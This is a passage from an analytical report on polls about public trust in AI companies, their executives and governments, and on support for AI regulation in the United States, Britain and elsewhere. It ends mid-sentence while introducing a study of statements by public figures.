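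In the CNBC poll, 45% of young adults said AI would hurt their careers, while 10% thought it would help. Only 8% thought AI shouldn't be regulated. When asked who should set the rules, 40% chose the federal government and 36% chose an independent expert body.

Income divides Americans more sharply than age does. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust, the share of people who say a group can be trusted to use AI responsibly minus the share who say it can't. For AI companies, net trust was +11 among people earning at least $100,000 a year and −22 among those earning under $50,000. Members of Congress are paid $174,000 a year, which puts them in the income group that trusts AI companies most, along with many of the people they meet at fundraisers. A legislator who relied on conversations at fundraisers would underestimate distrust of AI companies among poorer constituents.

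Among all adults, Morning Consult found net trust of −14 for AI companies, −22 for state and local government and −28 for the federal government. This is further evidence against the claim that Americans trust the companies less than politicians, and the question is about AI companies specifically rather than tech companies in general. But like YouGov's question about using technology responsibly, it concerns a task closer to the companies' own work than to the government's.

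### Britain

In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems. Only 9% trusted tech chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation, according to TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*. Pollsters rarely ask about anything so close to lobbying. Most questions about tech leaders concern how they run their companies or treat the public. Someone could trust Altman to build a safe product without trusting his advice on what the law should be.

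Neither TIME nor ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives a matching figure for politicians, so the 9% can't show which group the British trust less. ControlAI also has an interest in the poll because it champions many of the policies that YouGov asked about, including a licensing regime and a ban on smarter-than-human AI. It published the results alongside a statement from 16 lawmakers calling for new legislation. YouGov's involvement makes a rigged sample unlikely, but a client still influences which questions the pollster asks.

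Support for AI regulation can vary widely with the question asked. In ControlAI's poll, 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. When King's College London asked about close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development and innovation, 66% supported it. That is still high, so support doesn't depend on ControlAI's wording, but 66% is the better guide to what voters would accept once companies had made their case against a bill.

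British polls suggest that people trust the government no more than they trust technology companies. An older YouGov survey, *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, found that 18% of Britons thought technology companies would develop AI responsibly and 14% had confidence in British governments to regulate it effectively. More recently, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that favours stronger AI regulation, found that 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public's interest and 59% did not trust the government.

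Distrust of AI executives and distrust of politicians are connected. TechRound reported that 84% of people in the institute's polling feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when making AI rules. These people would probably not welcome a minister's announcement that the industry supports a bill.

Britain did not have America's party split on AI regulation when YouGov ran the older survey, in which 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters had confidence in governments to handle AI. Opinion of social media companies is more divided. YouGov's *Survey Results* (2026) found that in June 2026 these companies were viewed unfavourably by 46% of people who had voted for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, and 74% of Green voters. AI may also affect how people vote. *UK Compass*, a study of British attitudes to AI,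 found that voters who had left Labour since the 2024 election were markedly more worried about the technology than those who had stayed. But they may have left for other reasons, so this correlation is not enough to support the study's claim that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map".

Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, published in autumn 2026. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five aren't fans of the AI giants. The June survey didn't cover AI firms, but it found that 57% had an unfavourable view of social media companies, 62% of water and energy suppliers and 77% of tobacco companies. If the questions are comparable, AI companies are about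 as unpopular in Britain as water and energy suppliers.

### Other countries

Americans have unusually little faith in their government to regulate AI. Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares how many people in each trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly:

| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI |
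|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Average of all countries | 54% |
| Germany | 49% |
| France | 42% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

The American figure depends heavily on the pollster. Pew asked that same spring about trust in government to regulate AI "effectively" and found that 44% of Americans trusted theirs and 47% did not. America's last place is also uncertain, since Japan and Hungary were within two points of it.

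These surveys didn't ask about AI companies in the same terms, so they can't show whether people elsewhere trust executives less than politicians. They do suggest that people in countries more optimistic about AI also tend to trust their governments more to regulate it. Southeast Asians are among the highest on both measures, while North Americans and Europeans tend to be sceptical of both AI and government regulation of it. If distrust of the industry made people turn to government, one would expect the opposite pattern. But differences between countries have many causes and may not reflect how individuals within a country think.

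In Pew's survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An American company that urges a foreign government to copy the lighter US rules is therefore recommending the approach of a regulator that people there are likely to trust less than the EU.

### Trust in a chatbot and trust in its maker

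People trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, according to *A global snapshot of trust and AI* by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). CIP is a nonprofit that runs Global Dialogues, a series of surveys with about 1,000 participants around the world in each round. If that trust extended to AI companies, they would have a strong position in any argument with politicians.

In three rounds between March and August 2025, participants tended to agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. This doesn't show that they want AI to make those decisions. Someone who thinks her representative is incompetent might expect better decisions from almost any alternative.

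Other surveys found that few people want to let AI make decisions. YouGov found in December 2025 that 18% of British adults trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. According to Rutgers, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on a job application, a loan or parole without human supervision.

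In three separate rounds, CIP also found that people trust chatbots but not the companies that make them, though its questions about the two differed slightly. It asked whether chatbots would act in people's best interests and whether AI companies would do what is right. The split is understandable, because people learn from daily use how capable a chatbot is but learn much less about whether its maker means well. The maker also decides what to do with their data and which laws to lobby for.

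In one Generation Lab survey of Americans under 35, 61% had used ChatGPT in the past month. In another, 31% trusted Altman to act responsibly on AI. Even if everyone who trusted Altman used ChatGPT, about half of its young users would still not trust him.

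## Whether AI executives are seen as too powerful

Premise 2 is that the public thinks AI executives have too much power. Polls on the subject tend to combine three judgements: how much power a group has, whether that is too much, and whether the group is accountable for how it uses it. A group is accountable if somebody else can make it explain itself and punish it, for instance by removing its members from their posts. An airline pilot has almost complete power over her passengers, but few of them think she has too much, partly because a regulator can take away her licence.

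### Power and excess power

In May 2026 YouGov asked 2,170 American citizens how much political, economic and cultural power various groups have, and then whether it would be better if each group had more power or less. These figures come from YouGov's *Power of Groups* (2026):

| Group | Has a lot of political power | Should have less power | Should have more power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 75% | 62% | 13% |
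| CEOs | 50% | 55% | 12% |
| Men | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| White Americans | 45% | 29% | 25% |
| Tech executives | 44% | 49% | 13% |
| Bankers | 35% | 49% | 11% |
| Hollywood executives | 26% | 56% | 9% |

A poll finding that people think AI executives are powerful wouldn't show that people object to their power. People thought white Americans and tech executives had about the same political power, but far more wanted tech executives to have less. Only a quarter thought Hollywood executives had a lot of political power, yet more than half wanted them to have less power overall.

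Nearly half of people (49%) wanted tech executives to have less power, almost four times the share who wanted them to have more. Another 22% were content with things as they are. As many people wanted bankers to have less power, and even more wanted the same for chief executives in general. Democrats and Republicans held similar views of how much power tech executives should have, according to YouGov, even though the parties have diverged on trust in AI, so a company can't escape this objection by courting one party instead of the other.

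### Big Tech against big government

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother* reports that voters now see Big Tech as a greater threat to the country's future than big government. In a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, 52% chose Big Tech and 47% big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% big government.

The margin of error on Big Tech's 5-point lead is about 6 points, so the two could be tied among all voters. But Big Tech was 23 points behind in 2019, and a swing of 28 points is much too large to be chance. If the 2019 sample was also about 1,000, the margin of error on the swing is about 8.5 points, and it would be under 20 even if Fox had interviewed only 100 people that year. Some of the swing reflects a fall in the share of people who declined to choose, from 7% to 1%. But even if all of those 7% had picked Big Tech in 2019, big government would still have led by 16 points.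 Trump was president at both times, so a change of party in the White House can't explain the swing.

It is less clear what the change shows about views of power. Voters had to choose one threat, and some who chose Big Tech may fear the government nearly as much. Calling something a threat also implies that it is ill-intentioned or careless, as well as powerful. Chris Anderson, the Democratic pollster whose firm helps run the survey, suggested that voters were worried about power gathering in institutions "largely outside of public accountability", which is plausible, although the question didn't mention accountability. In the same poll, 79% felt that they controlled technology and 20% that it controlled them, so voters seem more worried about the companies than about the devices.

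Fox competes with Google and Meta for advertising, which gives it some reason to welcome the headline. But a Democratic firm and a Republican firm conduct the poll together, and the same answer choices produced the opposite result in 2019.

### Influence in Washington

Other pollsters have asked about political influence, which is closer to lobbying. In Navigator Research's *Influence on Politics* (2026), 1,000 registered voters chose up to four groups, from a list of 13, whose excessive influence on politics concerned them most. Billionaire CEOs came first with 52%, followed by wealthy donors with 41% and large corporations with 38%. Only 26% chose lobbyists.

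The same voters then chose up to three industries from a list of ten. Oil and gas companies led with 40%. Tech and AI companies, at 34%, worried voters about as much as drug and health insurance companies, at 35%.

The gap between the parties also differed between the two lists. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement to name billionaire CEOs (65% to 36%), but about as likely to name tech and AI companies (36% to 34%). Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* asks whether opposition to AI has become part of the argument over inequality. Navigator's figures suggest that many Democrats object more to great wealth than to AI, and that AI executives attract more hostility as billionaires than as makers of AI.

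Navigator's progressive pollsters say they want to inform "allies" as well as the press and elected leaders, and a finding that voters resent billionaires is useful to those allies. Attitudes to Trump also affect the answers. When Navigator asked who had too much influence over Trump personally, 48% named billionaire CEOs. *Who Americans Think is Influencing Politics* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that Republicans were at least 20 points less likely than Democrats to do so.

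Morning Consult asked only about tech companies in a December 2025 poll of 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of the largest tech companies. The project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that voters said by 61% to 19% that tech companies have too much influence in Washington, while 20% weren't sure. In Axios's *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties*, the project's director, Sacha Haworth, said Trump's "cozy relationship" with these companies was catching up with him.

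The wording of this question probably raised the figure. The pollster asked only whether the companies have "too much" influence, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests. In the published order, respondents had also just considered seven possible effects of AI, five of them harmful. A more even-handed question in the same poll described a White House dinner for Zuckerberg, Altman and other tech leaders, and offered a view for each side. On that question, 42% said such events let companies exert undue influence, while 35% said they let policymakers hear the concerns of business leaders. That 7-point lead is statistically significant in a sample this large, but it is much smaller than the gap between 61% and 19% on the first question.

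Many of these voters were probably not thinking about AI developers. In the same poll, 44% had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18% for Zuckerberg.

Voters also say, by 54% to 15%, that tech CEOs should stay out of politics entirely, according to a Rainey Center poll reported in Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*. The center, a think tank, publishes polls to draw attention to its policy work, so it benefits from striking results, but it has no obvious stake in whether voters want CEOs in politics. "Politics" could mean donating to candidates, endorsing them or testifying to Congress. Someone who wants Musk to stop funding campaigns might still be glad to hear Amodei warn senators about bioweapons.

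ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults taken in February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over military use of its models. By 53% to 29%, respondents said AI companies should be allowed to bar uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than be required to give the military full access. Two-thirds said companies had a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government disagreed. ITIF is a think tank partly funded by technology companies, and the result favors their interests. Still, letting a private company decide what the armed forces may do with its product gives it a great deal of power, so many people who complain about executives' power seem to object mainly to how they expect executives to use it.

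### Whom voters can remove

Bolt (2026) reported in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* that Amodei has conceded that "no one" elected him. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complained that Altman, who had said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, was not elected either. Both remarks rest on the fact that voters can remove politicians at the next election but not chief executives.

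Founders who control their companies' votes fit this description best. Zuckerberg holds special shares in Meta with ten votes each, which give him a majority of the votes even though he owns a much smaller part of the company. Nadella and Huang have no such protection, and their boards could dismiss them. OpenAI's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The public has no say in whether any of these executives keeps his job.

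Politicians are harder to vote out than the contrast with executives suggests. In most election years, more than nine in ten House members who seek re-election win. In seats that one party reliably wins, the only election that matters may be that party's primary, in which few people vote. A voter in Ohio can't vote against a Texas senator who blocks an AI bill. Nobody can vote Trump out either, because the Constitution bars him from being elected again.

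But voters can still replace a majority, even when most members hold safe seats. The Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024 and at least 259 in 2026. The public has no comparable way to change who runs the AI companies. The contrast therefore holds for Congress as a whole, though it is rather weak for any one member.

Executives can be held to account without elections. Customers can leave a company, courts can make it pay damages, and Congress can regulate it. A ChatGPT user who is fed up with Altman can switch to Claude the same day, but she has to wait for an election to vote against her senator. Someone who loses his job to AI but has never used it can't put pressure on the company this way, because he isn't a customer.

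Officials can also ignore the public between elections. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens about AI, and concludes that policymakers weren't really listening. Austin criticizes officials as well as executives, because both attend the private meetings she objects to.

Pollsters have measured accountability much less than power. Their closest questions are about openness and outside checks, which would make companies more accountable. In April 2025, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies in September 2026. But supporting such standards doesn't necessarily mean thinking AI companies are unaccountable, since people support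 safety standards for car makers too.

### Executives compared with governments

No pollster seems to have asked directly whether AI executives have more power than elected officials. The 40 groups in YouGov's poll and the 13 in Navigator's included no politicians. Commentators who say that the public sees AI executives as the real rulers would need such a comparison to support their claim. Premise 2 doesn't depend on one, because people can think executives are too powerful without thinking they are more powerful than Congress.

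The closest evidence comes from Europe and is about companies rather than executives. In June 2025, YouGov asked more than 2,000 people each in France, Germany and Spain whether Big Tech or the European Union was more powerful. Half of French respondents, 48% of Germans and 55% of Spaniards said Big Tech, while between 9% and 15% said the EU (Euronews, 2025). The poll's sponsors, People vs Big Tech and WeMove Europe, were campaigning for the EU to break up Google's advertising business, and portraying companies as far more powerful than governments helped their case. The EU is also an unusual comparison, since it has no army and many of its citizens would struggle to say what it does.

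King's College London's *Public think super rich are now more powerful than governments* (2023) found that, when ChatGPT was only months old, 39% of people in Britain already ranked the very rich as the most powerful group, while 24% ranked governments first. In 2018, governments had led by 33% to 29%, but the researchers changed their method between the two surveys, so the size of the shift is uncertain. A parliamentary group on inclusive growth led the research, and one of its partners, the Fairness Foundation, is concerned with wealth inequality, so both had reason to publicise the result. Even so, the 2023 figures make it unlikely that AI executives created the belief that unelected people are in charge; people probably held that belief already and later applied it to them.

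### Backlash or resignation

Looking powerful could hurt a company's lobbying. Voters may see each request as an attempt to get more power, and a politician can win credit by refusing. Looking powerful could also help, if opponents decide the company will win anyway and stop trying.

Polls show more signs of backlash than of resignation. Axios reported that in the Little Tech Association's poll, 71% said Big Tech has too much power, 68% supported using antitrust law against tech companies, and only 3% were opposed. People vs Big Tech's *Large majority of French, German and Spanish public back tough EU stance* (2025) reported that about two-thirds of the European respondents wanted the EU to enforce its laws on Big Tech even if that damaged relations with Trump. If the share was similar in Spain, where 55% thought the companies were more powerful than the EU, at least a fifth of Spanish respondents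 held both views. But people who wanted enforcement may not have expected it to happen.

People who felt resigned would drop out of politics, and there is a little evidence that some do. King's College London found that 28% of Britons who wouldn't vote for any party belong to the group that feels most powerless, compared with 13% of the public. But 23% of Reform UK's supporters also belong to that group, and they have responded to feeling powerless by backing a populist party. In America, 64% told YouGov that people like them have little or no power. An experiment could show whether feeling powerless leads people to give up or push back on AI. Researchers would tell some respondents that a company is dominant and others that the same company is struggling, then ask everyone whether they support its request and whether they expect it to succeed.

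Specialists sound more resigned than the public. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts, 75% expected private actors to gain leverage over governments by 2035, and only 5% thought that regulators, courts and other domestic institutions would keep up with AI (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). The experts didn't welcome this, and one of their main fears was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to oversee it. An official who thinks the companies are bound to win may settle for less than she could have got.

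A reputation for power also affects legislators differently from voters. A senator who believes that a super PAC will spend millions against him may give way before it spends anything, so its donors benefit from looking powerful. If voters notice the same money, his opponents can make an issue of it. A company would therefore do best to look powerful to legislators while voters pay no attention. That is easier with a little-known amendment, such as the immunity clause that Issue One says Meta sought in the Kids Online Safety Act, than with a preemption bill that stays in the news for months.

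## Why people want rules from a government they distrust

Premise 3 is that people distrust AI executives and therefore want government, not the companies, to set the rules. Greater trust in government doesn't seem to explain this preference. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that more Americans doubted the government's ability to regulate AI (67%) than doubted that companies would develop it responsibly (59%). Yet in another survey that began the same day, most respondents said the government was regulating AI too little.

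### Demand for rules, doubts about politicians

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania conducted that second survey, of 1,330 adult citizens, between 17 February and 20 March. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said too little, as did 83% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative and even 43% of those who expected it to be very positive.

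Annenberg repeated the question between 16 June and 19 July, mostly with the same people, and 68% said too little. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the change since spring between a fall of 2 points and a rise of 7, so opinion may not have moved. Trump signed his order on voluntary cybersecurity evaluations on 2 June, between the two surveys, and if people noticed it, most were still not satisfied.

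Neither party has convinced many voters that it would handle AI well. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March, 20% said Republicans were better on AI and 19% said Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reported that another 24% saw little difference and 33% thought neither party would do a good job. Some of this is general dislike of politicians. NBC News (2026) reported that 51% of voters in the same poll had negative feelings about the Republican Party and 52% about the Democratic Party.

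Seven months later, a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, had a similar result. On AI, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

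In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. One of them, Utah science teacher Stephanie Stewart, complained that the government was letting AI companies "do whatever they want". She has little faith in the government on AI because it regulates too little, which is consistent with wanting more rules.

### Who should run advanced AI

In March and April 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 American adults and asked more directly whom they would trust (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Respondents first rated how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". The question gave the US government and non-profit organisations as examples. On a ten-point scale, 48% answered 10 and 78% answered 6 or more. The wording probably raised the ratings, since few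 people would call oversight by a responsible entity unimportant.

Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The seven options, in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common single answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

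Sargent and colleagues take "none of the above" to mean that respondents had no opinion. Some may instead have distrusted every option, as nearly half of respondents did when the Little Tech Association asked a similar question.

Partnerships were popular, and both kinds involve governments. Sargent and colleagues describe a public-private partnership as government authority combined with private expertise, and a multinational one as coordination among governments. People who chose either were rejecting the US government acting alone, not government involvement altogether.

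Running a system is also different from regulating it, so someone who wants private firms to run advanced AI may still want strict federal rules for those firms.

Sargent and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how the two answers are related, holding age, income, sex and views on American and Chinese leadership in AI constant. In the model, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rather than "none of the above" rose by about 23% with each extra point of importance that a person gave to oversight. The equivalent odds rose by about 12% for the US government and fell by about 9% for private firms.

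Subtracting the last figure from the one before it gives 0.208, so each extra point on the oversight rating multiplied the odds of choosing government over firms by about 1.23. A person who rated oversight 10 had odds about 2.8 times as high as those of a similar person who rated it 5. People who rated oversight higher were therefore more likely to choose government over companies, even on a question about who should run the systems.

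### Who should write the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about rules for AI rather than its operation. In December 2025, they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Participants chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random.

Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, which let them measure how much each one affected people's choices.

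The table gives the percentage-point difference in how often participants chose proposals with each feature.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over tech firms |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| China | +1.3 | +10.5 |
| India | +3.0 | +1.6 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 |

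Sampling error could account for China's result on safety, both of India's results, and South Africa's on government.

Americans did prefer rules written by government to rules written by technology firms, as premise 3 claims. But they cared six times as much about the purpose of the rules as about who wrote them. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that, given two national proposals, Americans would choose a safety proposal from technology firms over an innovation proposal from the government about 57% of the time.

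The study may overstate the appeal of self-regulation. Participants read that the firms' proposal would strengthen safety, and had no reason to doubt it. In real life, people can suspect that a company's safety rules will be weak or that the company will ignore them.

Distrust of technology companies doesn't seem to explain why people in the study want AI regulated. With other characteristics held constant, people with high trust in these companies scored 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for regulation than people with low trust, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust in government made no clear difference either. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity.

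This comparison could hide an effect of distrust. Distrusting the companies may make AI seem riskier, and holding perceived risk constant would then remove part of that effect. But even with nothing held constant, the correlation between trust in technology companies and support for regulation was close to zero (0.04). That figure combines all seven countries, so the relationship could be stronger among Americans.

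People who trusted government more had a stronger preference for rules written by government. The preference was weaker among people who trusted technology companies more, though even they leaned slightly towards government. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned these comparisons, so these findings are less certain than the main results.

Somebody who distrusts both groups is therefore pulled in both directions. Such people are common, because trust in government and trust in technology companies tend to go together (correlation 0.44). This may be one reason Americans' overall preference for government is so small.

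### Why doubt and demand go together

People may want rules to check whoever holds power, even if they have little faith in those who enforce them. A tenant who distrusts both her landlord and the courts still wants a written lease. In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make key decisions, according to Futurum's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. However, if people wanted regulation mainly to check the companies, support for it should have risen with distrust of them, and Lundgren and Tallberg found no such pattern. Their results fit better with people wanting a check on the technology, whoever builds it.

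Another possibility is that people doubt politicians but have more faith in agencies and experts. *AI Governance*, from the non-profit Fathom, reports that 71% of Americans surveyed trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. The 14-point gap between agencies and elected officials supports this explanation. Respondents might think of Congress when asked about confidence in government, and of the officials who approve medicines when asked about regulation.

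But technology companies also scored 10 points higher than federal agencies, so a preference for agencies can't explain why people would want the government in charge instead of the companies. In a survey by the research centre GovAI (2019), Americans already trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI. In an earlier Fathom poll, 56% trusted independent experts, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government (Fathom, 2025).

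Fathom takes no money from corporations, but it has a stake in the figure for experts. It publicised the latest results while state legislators were considering bills on independent verification of AI products, as its *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* notes. It had no obvious reason to want a high figure for technology companies, which is four times the one in Anthropic's survey, perhaps because respondents took "key decisions" to mean that the companies would be deciding alone.

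Respondents may also agree with almost any call for safety. Gallup and the think tank SCSP found majority support for government regulation of AI, shared rules among companies, testing by independent experts and cooperation between countries. A country could have all four, but people who support every proposal reveal little about which they would choose. Lundgren and Tallberg's participants also rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale.

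This habit of agreeing probably inflates support for regulation, but it can't account for all of it. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount, and about two-thirds of people said too little. Participants in the experiment chose between two proposals, so there was no statement to agree with, and Americans still preferred safety to innovation by 17 points. Careless answers don't explain that result either, because preferences were slightly stronger among participants who passed a test of whether they were reading the questions.

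Party partly explains why people want rules from a government they distrust. In early 2026, Pew found that 74% of Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, and Annenberg found that 77% thought it had done too little. Those figures add up to 151%, so if the two samples were alike, at least 51% of Democrats held both views. For Republicans, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 14%. Many Democrats who held both views probably doubt Trump's administration rather than federal regulation in general.

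The evidence therefore supports only part of premise 3. Americans want more regulation, and they slightly prefer that the government write it rather than technology firms. But fear of AI explains these views better than distrust of the people who run AI companies does, so demand for rules would not necessarily fall if an executive became more popular.

### When the rules have a price

Most of these questions mention no drawbacks, although almost any real bill has some. Fathom tried to correct this in its latest survey of 2,036 people, conducted between 29 January and 4 February 2026. It asked people to rate principles for AI, then restated some of the principles with a drawback included, and finally made people choose between competing aims.

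Mentioning a downside made little difference. Accountability for harm was still important to 87% of people "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and verification of AI products to 86% "even if it slows innovation". Neither downside would clearly fall on respondents themselves, as a more expensive subscription would.

Answers changed much more when people had to choose between aims. In Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), 90% said it was important to verify that AI products for children were safe before children used them. But the public was split when the alternative was a faster launch with continued monitoring, according to Fathom. A company that opposes testing before release would therefore do better to offer monitoring than to argue that testing is unnecessary.

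Support also fell when rules might limit American control. With no trade-off mentioned, 83% wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) until its risks were better understood. When respondents had to choose, 49% favoured international coordination on it and 41% favoured full American control. Some of that fall comes from the question format, since an attractive alternative draws people away from any proposal. In a closer comparison reported by Axios, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% if the United States would have to cede control.

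On the question most relevant to self-regulation, people preferred shared decision-making about AI to leaving decisions to the companies by 53% to 35%. The share who would leave decisions to the companies was still much larger than the 8% in Annenberg's surveys who thought the government had regulated AI too much.

Support also depends on how strict a proposal sounds. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* tested two replies to the argument that data centres bring economic development. A call to build them while protecting consumers and the environment, and making technology companies pay their fair share, had a net score of +44. A call to slow or stop construction scored +4. The second reply also attacked "tech billionaires", so the 40-point gap doesn't measure strictness alone, but it does suggest that hostility to rich executives is not enough to make a halt popular.

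### What distrust of government offers the companies

In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people with low trust in government supported regulation about as much as people with high trust. A company that opposes an AI safety bill may therefore not achieve much by arguing that Washington would botch it, since many voters would agree but might want the bill anyway. The finding is a correlation, however, and a well-made advertisement about government incompetence could still change minds.

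Distrust of government is more useful to a company that proposes a different regulator. Anthropic's draft bill and the September accord both provide for outside evaluators, which could appeal to the 71% of respondents who trusted independent experts to govern AI. How much it appeals to them might depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, because people who trust "independent experts" may not be thinking of a firm whose largest client is the company it inspects.

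In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to lead and 33% weren't sure. Supporters of a single federal standard, including OpenAI and Google, can cite this result, but people can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to stop the states from acting. Most of these respondents also thought the government had done too little, so they would have reason to object if a federal law removed state rules without replacing them.

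Companies can make a stronger case against some proposals by citing competition with China than by citing government incompetence. In the RAND survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to want the US government or private firms, rather than nobody on the list, to run advanced AI. These views help a company opposing an international agreement to slow AI development. They help less against domestic safety rules, because in the AP-NORC poll slightly under half of adults said competing with China was highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

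Legislators may also differ from the public in what persuades them. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, but its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. Most members of Congress belong to the first group. If they share its views, a company would be more likely to persuade them by arguing that a rule will slow innovation than by asking them to let the industry write its own rules.

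## Whether distrust of a speaker lowers support for the speaker's position

According to premise 4, people support a proposal less when someone they distrust asks for it. Polls of trust can't test this, because they don't connect what people think of a speaker with what they think of the proposal. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% of 1,690 American adults thought AI companies had designed their proposed rules mainly to benefit themselves, while 9% thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% didn't know enough to say. But people can suspect a company's motives and still like its proposal.

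Correlations between trust and policy views also don't establish whether distrust of a speaker lowers support for the speaker's position. In a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing or banning advanced AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no such link across seven countries. Even a strong link might not mean that trust shapes policy views, since someone who thinks AI is safe has a reason both to trust its makers and to oppose restrictions on them. Both surveys also measured support for regulation in general, not for policies that a particular company wanted.

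### The experiment that would test it

To test premise 4, a researcher would describe one AI policy, such as a single national standard in place of state laws, to everyone in the same words. Only the sentence about who backs it would vary, and chance would decide which version each person read. Any difference in support larger than sampling error would then be the effect of the name. Here are two sets of invented results, with 1,000 people in each group:

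| Who is said to back the policy | Support if the executive's name puts people off | Support if people ignore the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 50% | 50% |
| Chief executive of an AI company | 42% | 50% |
| University scientist | 57% | 57% |

Naming the executive lowers support for the policy by 8 points in the first column, well over the margin of error of about 4.4 points. It does not lower support in the second column, where the whole gap between the executive and the scientist comes from the scientist's popularity. A researcher without a control group would see the executive trailing the scientist in both columns and might conclude that distrust had lowered support in both.

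The commentators' argument holds only if the first column is correct. If the second column is closer to the truth, an executive gains nothing by endorsing a bill but does not harm it, and the bill's popularity depends on its contents.

To test whether distrust caused the loss of support, the researcher could ask people a week before the experiment how much they trust AI executives, then check whether Altman's name reduced support more among those who distrusted them. Otherwise, the loss might have another cause, such as people assuming that any bill Altman supports must be complicated.

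Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on an AI policy in 2025 or 2026, so premise 4 remains untested for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg varied who would write the rules but not who was campaigning for them. Experiments on election advertising measure support for candidates rather than for policies.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came close without meaning to. They asked American voters to rate statements about AI by five public figures, with the names removed:

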